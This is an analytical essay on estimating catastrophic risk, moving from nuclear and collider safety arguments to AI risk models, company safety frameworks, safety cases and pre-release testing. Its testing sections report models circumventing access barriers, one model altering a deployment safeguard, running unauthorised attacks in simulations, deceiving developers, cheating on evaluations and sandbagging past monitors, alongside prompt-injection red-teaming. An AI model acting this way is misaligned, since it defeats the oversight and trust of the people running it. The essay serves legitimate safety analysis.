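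The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers were relying on lithium-6, which produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when a neutron hits it. They treated lithium-7 as practically inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, which made extra tritium and greatly increased the yield. The designers understood the theory, but their model of the bomb left out this reaction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that capable people made this mistake in a hard science, knowing that the stakes were high.

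The ignition calculation held, and I think the main reason is how each group handled what it didn't know.

Konopinski and his colleagues gave the unknown reaction rate the largest value that seemed physically possible, so any error probably made them overestimate the danger. Bravo's designers wanted a realistic estimate of the yield, but their estimate was too low because they left out a reaction they thought unimportant. The ignition question was also easier, because it required only knowing which of two quantities was larger.

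A worst-case calculation can leave out a process too. Konopinski and his colleagues conceded that the air might burn in some more complicated way they had not considered.

### What cosmic rays show about colliders

Particle colliders smash beams together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven, in New York, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert every nucleus it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Another fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Most of the concern over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, was about microscopic black holes.

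Physicists answered that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, many with far more energy than a collider can produce, constantly strike the Earth and the Moon, and neither has been destroyed. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require a correct theory of strange matter, which physicists don't have.

But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris flies on at enormous speed and may pass through a planet without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the debris can be slow enough to stay. In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague addressed this for RHIC by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced, and new stars would absorb them and explode. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, based on the number of exploding stars that astronomers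 see. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the 2 in a billion bound.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that even a bound this low was not obviously acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a risk of 2 in a billion per year allows up to 13 expected deaths per year of operation, not counting future generations. No regulator would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 13 bystanders a year. The bound was a ceiling, and the physicists who derived it had theoretical reasons to think the real risk was zero, but Kent's objection still applies to anyone who relies on the bound alone.

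Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different problem in 2005. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because only planets that escaped them still have people to look back. Even if disasters had destroyed 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets, people on the last one would see a perfect safety record. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If disasters were frequent, most observers should live early in the history of the universe, before disaster reached them, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a danger, but nobody noticed it until RHIC had been running for five years.

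For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano repaired the cosmic-ray argument in 2008 by adding independent arguments to it. Several theories predict that a microscopic black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped, and survived, charged black holes made by cosmic rays. If a black hole neither evaporated nor kept a charge, white dwarfs and neutron stars would be dense enough to stop it even if it were moving fast. Astronomers see very old stars of both kinds, so black holes that could consume a planet quickly can't be forming there. Slower ones would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the Earth.

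### When the argument itself may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster in their paper, but Mangano mentioned one below 10<sup>-40</sup> in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that confident that an argument contains no mistake. Ord and colleagues turn this objection into a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

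X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is unsound contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 100 times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. More precise calculations within the same argument would barely change the total. A second, independent argument would help much more. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of both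 being unsound would be 1 in a million, and with the other numbers unchanged the total risk would fall to about 1.1 in a billion.

The chance of error may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1 to 2% of cases, even though they know that a wrong dose can kill.

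The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as an example. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a number that low and said that the safety report should not be the last word, but they had no good argument for a higher number either. The formula is most useful for showing where more checking would help.

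### What carries over to AI

Each new frontier model is something like a first trial, because it is more capable than any its developers have studied. They have no equivalent of the ignition calculation. Radiation losses limit how far a fire in the air can spread, but no known law limits what a model can do after a given amount of training. The cosmic-ray argument doesn't carry over well either. It is reassuring about colliders because Earth has survived cosmic-ray collisions more energetic than the ones they produce, but older models are weaker than the new one.

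Developers can still borrow the habit of assuming the worst. If they can't predict whether a model will try to leave its sandbox, they can assume it will and work out what it could reach on that hardware. They can also look for safety arguments that would not all fail for the same reason.

Some people object that any probability is a guess without a theory or a long record. In reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger.

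The shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, there is no alternative to rough expert judgement. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give the resulting estimate.

### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI safety, urged AI companies to follow Compton's supposed example by calculating the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He hopes that if several companies calculate the constant in the same way, the results will create political pressure for safety measures. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate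 threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported his own estimate of a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, proposed the term in their paper. They note that existing estimates differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks loss of control is the default outcome, Dario Amodei has put the chance at 10 to 20%, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers it negligible. Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk may recur. If control has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of having kept it falls to half after about 69 years. With a 10% chance of failure each year, that takes less than seven years.

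"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" takes a step towards measuring the chance of catastrophe by testing whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones in four simple games. With the same gap in general ability between the models, supervision succeeded in about 9% of cases in one game and 52% in another. Nobody knows which game, if any, resembles the supervision of a superintelligent system, so the results can't yet support a figure such as 90%. Konopinski and his colleagues could assume the worst case because they knew which quantity they were missing.

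A published estimate would also need a limit to compare it with. In Nautilus's version of the story, Compton chose the limit before he saw the estimate, which left less room to explain away a result above it.

### Building a number from parts

Nuclear engineers usually estimate the chance of a meltdown by breaking it into smaller events, as the US Reactor Safety Study did in 1975. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree starts from a first fault and follows what might happen next. Engineers estimate a probability for each branch, then combine the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe attempts to do the same for AI, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. They warn that the nuclear method depends on listing most of the ways a system might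 fail, which engineers can't do for a general-purpose AI system.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one approach. Analysts take a scenario and estimate how often its first event happens, how likely each later step is and how much harm follows. They begin with historical data, then ask experts how an AI model with a given test score would change each estimate. A computer runs the scenario many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which gives a range for the yearly harm.

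In an example with invented numbers, a company runs 50 hazardous tests a year. The sandbox has a gap in 1 test out of 100, the model uses a gap 1 time in 10, and when it does, 1 time in 5 nobody notices before it does harm. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.01 testing accidents a year, or one per century.

That multiplication assumes the steps are independent. Suppose half the tests involve weak models that never use a gap, and that staff would always catch in time if they did. The other half involve strong models that use a gap 1 time in 5, and when they do, staff fail to notice 2 times in 5. The averages are the same as before, but the expected rate of accidents doubles to one every 50 years. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified because a system that is good at one step of a scenario is usually good at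 the others.

Another approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can show how steps are linked and how a safeguard changes the result. But it needs an estimate for every combination of an event's causes, so an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 estimates. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

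The estimates mostly come from experts, and there are few to ask. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) relied on nine cybersecurity experts whom the researchers could easily reach. For one ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for such a failure. Some researchers save time by using language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this circular, since the estimates then come from the same kind of system that is being assessed.

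Most of this work deals with deliberate misuse, especially cyberattacks, because that is where the data are best. Accidents caused by a loss of control have no comparable history.

### Do the numbers mislead?

An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no such records exist for a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues also report concern at the workshop that adding detail to a model with poor data creates a "false sense of accuracy". Because analysts can cover only some of the possible scenarios, many results may be lower bounds, which can show that a project is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

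Estimates also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. Compton's figure changed in much the same way.

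Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* goes further, arguing that people should examine the actual routes to a disaster before accepting a seemingly precise probability, and that the dangers usually turn out to resemble familiar ones with familiar remedies. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment. Their argument is a good objection to a bare figure like Hubinger's, but a weaker one to a risk model, which has to spell out the route before anyone can put numbers on it. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the risk of losing control "unusually ambiguous" and says that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible.

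For now, risk models are better for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a project is safe enough to start. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. In the invented example, monitoring that halves the chance of an escape going unnoticed also halves the risk, whether the starting estimate was one accident in 100 years or one in 50.

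## Setting limits and arguing that they are met

Monitoring may halve a risk, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining half is acceptable. Compton supposedly chose his limit before he saw the estimate. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why that is hard to do for a new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. He advised favoring technologies that people can easily correct later, rather than relying on forecasts.

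An AI company faces a small version of the dilemma with every new model. Before training, it can cancel or redesign the run at little cost, but it doesn't know what the model will be able to do. After training, it knows much more, but it has spent the money and customers are waiting.

The money can also affect how people read the evidence. Suppose a company decides that a score of 50% on a hacking test would be a danger sign, and its new model scores 55%. The staff may notice that some of the answers were in the training data and conclude that the score overstates the model's ability. They may be right, but they probably wouldn't have looked for the flaw if the model had scored 45%. NASA officials reasoned in a similar way when they treated unexplained damage to an O-ring as evidence of a safety factor of three. Writing a limit down in advance can't prevent this, but it lets other people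 see when someone has moved the limit.

### The parts of a safety framework

Several leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are rules that base safeguards and decisions on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the usual parts: a list of hazards, capability thresholds, required safeguards and a named decision-maker. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to meet new laws in California and the EU, but still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

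The hazards are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI included only hazards that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face caused far less harm than that, so a company can follow a framework like this one and still have accidents that matter a great deal to the people affected.

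A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each hazard. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while one at the Critical threshold could open a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. But the final decision also involves "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so the company could still decide that a model is below a threshold despite its score.

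OpenAI lists these specific safeguards for models at the High threshold:

| Hazard | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Security controls | None listed | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against misalignment | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | None listed | None listed |

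Security controls protect the model from theft and tampering. A general rule also requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argues that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critique also notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

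Most of the rules at the High threshold apply at release, but at the Critical threshold they also apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The company must then halt further development "until we have specified" safeguards of a Critical standard. Taken literally, this would let development resume once OpenAI had written the standard down, although another passage requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently while development continues. In 2025 OpenAI had not written the standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

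A limit on development only works if someone tests the model during development. OpenAI's framework requires tests before a release or a major internal deployment, but during training only if the company's forecasts suggest the model could already pose a severe risk. If the forecasts underestimate the model, it could cross the limit during training without anyone noticing.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The chief executive, who also answers for the company's revenue, appoints the group's members. A committee of the board can review the decision, but only the board can overrule the chief executive. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and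 says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

Astra was the first test of the Critical rules. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. This standard puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model is below the threshold. The framework allows this because it requires OpenAI to add safeguards even for models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical.

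After the finding, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation, and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Safety and alignment work had priority in the move to new, more secure environments.

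In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, by which time it had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it made a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which confirmed the alarming result. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

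The designation required safeguards against people using Astra for serious attacks and against Astra taking harmful, unauthorised actions. OpenAI needed these safeguards during development as well as before release. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It planned to make the model widely available but to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

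OpenAI accepted delays to Astra's development and release, but it is less clear whether it kept to its own rule. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new controls. That fits the rule if those controls amounted to the missing Critical standard, but OpenAI described them in blog posts and had not yet updated the framework. It was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In effect, OpenAI worked out the details of its strictest limit after it had trained a model that needed them, another instance of Collingridge's dilemma.

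### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the dropped pledge

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company also sets alert thresholds, which should give it time to respond before a model reaches a dangerous level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies. Google DeepMind had reviewed safety mainly before external launches. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

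Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy originally had the strongest rule for development, a pledge to pause training if the company lacked adequate safeguards. By 2025 the policy also called for an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

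Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish plans for future safeguards and regular reports on the risks from its models.

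Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while its competitors continued. If only the most careful company stops, the others determine how fast AI develops, and the careful company loses its influence and its access to the most advanced models for safety research.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that, without sharp thresholds, the danger could grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

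I think Kaplan's argument is a reasonable case against making such a pledge, but a weaker one for dropping it. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and people relied on the pledge because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would hurt the company. Barkett and colleagues would count a rule that loosens under pressure from rivals as a sign of drift, though outsiders may learn more from the new reports than they did from the old policy. Anthropic can still choose to stop, as it did when it delayed pretraining in November 2026, but nobody outside the company could have counted on that.

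OpenAI also has an exception for competition, under which it may lower its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other company and announce the change, which would at least let outsiders know that it had lowered its safeguards.

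### Claim, argument and evidence

A company can use a threshold to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but not to judge whether the ones it has built are strong enough. Other hazardous industries make that judgment with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

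A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. For a bridge, the claim might be that it can safely carry 40-tonne lorries, and the evidence might be that engineers drove a 60-tonne load across it and found no damage. The argument might include the point that the steel will be as strong in ten years as it was on the day of the test. Writing the argument out lets critics challenge it, for example by pointing out that the engineers tested the bridge in summer and that this kind of steel becomes brittle in the cold.

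Safety cases grew out of accidents. Britain developed them for nuclear plants after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator. This required operators to find the hazards on their own platforms and show that they had dealt with them, whereas previously they could follow a list of detailed rules without considering what might destroy the platform.

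*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about deploying a model and about developing it, including training. Covering development matters because the serious AI accidents of 2026 happened before release.

### How a safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in service for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The pipe had been a danger for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have identified that danger.

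Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards still open. QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the work independently, approved it without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod, having flown for so long, was "safe anyway".

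They had started from the conclusion and collected documents to support it. Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operated the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the name would no longer imply that the equipment was safe.

AI companies face the same temptation, because a team that wants to continue a training run has a strong reason to write a safety case that lets it continue.

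### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

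The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, their main recommendations are that developers remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep testing whether the model can escape, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this recognition reaches a set level. The guidelines apply only to RL training, so they don't cover internal use or release.

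The proposed rules for making decisions are a bigger change from the Preparedness Framework. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Under the framework, the chief executive can overrule the safety advisers. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alarm in time. In August, OpenAI had instead expected its staff to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

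The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This might prevent the indifference that Haddon-Cave found, but it could also encourage managers to make a case look better than it is. All the reviewers in the proposal work for the company, and the Nimrod case suggests that even an outside reviewer is of little use unless they read the evidence and are willing to reject it.

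In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought that implementing it fully would put companies "miles ahead" of where they were. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

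### A short case for one week of training

Suppose a team wants to continue an RL run for another week. Its main claim is that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company's training systems. Three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model rarely tries to leave its environment. | In tests, it left decoy targets alone. | The model may have recognised the tests. |
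| If it tries, the isolation holds. | Other strong models tried to get out and failed. | The model in training may be more capable than those models. |
| If the isolation fails, staff stop the run in time. | Monitors caught bad behaviour that staff had planted. | Real bad behaviour may look different. |

The argument is that serious harm requires all three claims to fail. This is stronger than relying on any one claim, but a sufficiently capable model could make all three fail at once.

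OpenAI's work on Astra is an example of evidence for the first claim. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company built tests in which a model could attack decoy systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of one set of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but never attacking in tests doesn't prove that the rate is zero. A model that misbehaves in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. In a run with 100,000 attempts, the same model would try to get out about 1,000 times, so the team still needs good isolation and monitoring.

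The weakest assumption is that this week's evidence will still apply next week. The team tested the model before the extra training, and that training is meant to change the model. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Before the end of the month, it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its own actions and more willing to go ahead without permission. The team's case should therefore expire at the end of the week. It should also specify in advance a capability gain that would end the run sooner, and someone has to keep testing the model for that gain.

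## Testing a model before it is used

Most of the evidence in a safety case for an AI model comes from tests that developers run before they use or release the model. Developers measure the model's ability and behaviour, attack it themselves, let outsiders test it and release it in stages. All these methods are much better at finding common failures than rare ones.

### Capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. They often switch off its safeguards to learn what it could do if those failed. A company can then compare the result with its capability thresholds.

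In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from a test in which each model had to take control of one part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

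Success proves only that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company.

Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing one, because the model may have run out of time or lacked good tools. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable agents appeared to be. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security testing firm Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the firm's "Elite" challenges, but it might solve some with a larger computing budget. High scores can also mislead. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model got its score.

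### Tests of behaviour and honesty

A model that can break into a network may never try to, so developers also test how often it misbehaves when doing so would help it finish a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes several such tests.

One test begins just after the model has run into a barrier, such as a message denying it access. The model should respect the barrier, but GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In an honesty test, the model gets a question it would normally need a search tool to answer, but the tool doesn't work. The model fails if its answer doesn't mention this, and Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

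OpenAI made many of these tests difficult on purpose, so the failure rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. To get closer to ordinary use, the company had both models redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that its staff had previously given to coding agents. Another AI model imitated the tools' responses. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and flagged 73 by Sol and 34 by Astra. In one of the cases flagged for Astra, a user had asked for an unreviewed change to go live, and Astra altered the safeguard that blocked it.

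Astra's rate is about 1 in 1,600 similar tasks. But the monitor can make mistakes, and OpenAI warns that outside customers use the model differently from its staff.

### Red-teaming

Red-teamers try to make a model or its safeguards fail. They may be people or other AI models, and they often adjust their approach based on the model's responses. A single forbidden response usually counts as a success, so results depend heavily on how many tries they get. Gray Swan, a testing company, tried to misdirect models by hiding instructions in the material the models were working on. Its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

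A model trained to resist known attacks may not resist new ones. So for some tests, OpenAI used attacks from a system that had not been used in Astra's training. Even so, a red team that finds no flaws has shown only that its methods failed in the time available.

Much red-teaming concerns misuse, but developers can also use it to prepare for accidents by checking whether their monitors would catch a misbehaving model. OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately on certain tests, and Astra could do so without alerting monitors built to detect this. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would underperform on its own initiative. But if a later model did, its low scores on capability evaluations might understate its abilities, and the monitors might not catch it.

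### Outside testing

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a good result, and they bring different ideas. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its experts first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections blocked them, but later found that combining them with a way of misleading the agent produced an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Perrow warned about this kind of interaction between small faults.

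Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested it in a simulation based on incidents in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. Each model received a hacking exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside the exercise, so no attack could reach a real system. The filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity were off.

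Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

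The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card reports that AISI counted 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The 12% may differ from the 29.2% because the figures come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting.

The main limitation is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that its surroundings are simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI replies that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real incidents, so Astra might do the same. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also meant to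 block such attacks, though AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may be needed as well.

AISI and OpenAI both gave the two models very hard hacking tasks but ranked them in opposite orders. In OpenAI's decoy tests, Sol often attacked and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra was over four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack. Astra's greater hacking skill may explain part of the difference, since AISI counted completed attacks. But AISI also found more unauthorised activity of other kinds from Astra, such as deceiving developers with fake identities. A company that had run only the decoy tests would have thought Astra clearly safer than Sol in this situation.

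### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a few users access first and admits more if nothing goes badly wrong. While these users do real work with the model, the company watches for incidents, complaints and alerts from its monitors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6, open only to users the White House had approved. OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse while still letting legitimate users get their work done. With GPT-6 Astra, it added a period of restricted use inside the company before more of its staff could use the model as a coding agent.

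When a company releases a model in stages, the small first group of users may not encounter a rare failure. If a model fails once in 50,000 uses, there is a 98% chance that the first 1,000 uses will include no failures, while a million uses would produce about 20. Staged release finds these failures by letting them happen, so it suits failures that do little damage and that the company can reverse.

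### Why rare failures escape

Suppose a model completes n independent test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would produce n runs without a failure less than one time in twenty. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

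After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A model with that failure rate would fail 3,000 times in ten million uses. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't rule out 3,000.

A model that fails once in 50,000 runs would have about an 82% chance (0.99998 to the 10,000th power) of passing the same test with 10,000 clean runs. It would then fail about 200 times in ten million uses. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 50,000, testers would need 150,000 clean runs. If each run cost $168, like a typical attempt on Zero Energy, the test would cost about $25 million.

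The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Testers might reach 10,000 runs by repeating 100 scenarios 100 times each. If the model always passes or always fails a given scenario, the repeats add nothing. The testers then have only 100 separate results, and the bound is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000.

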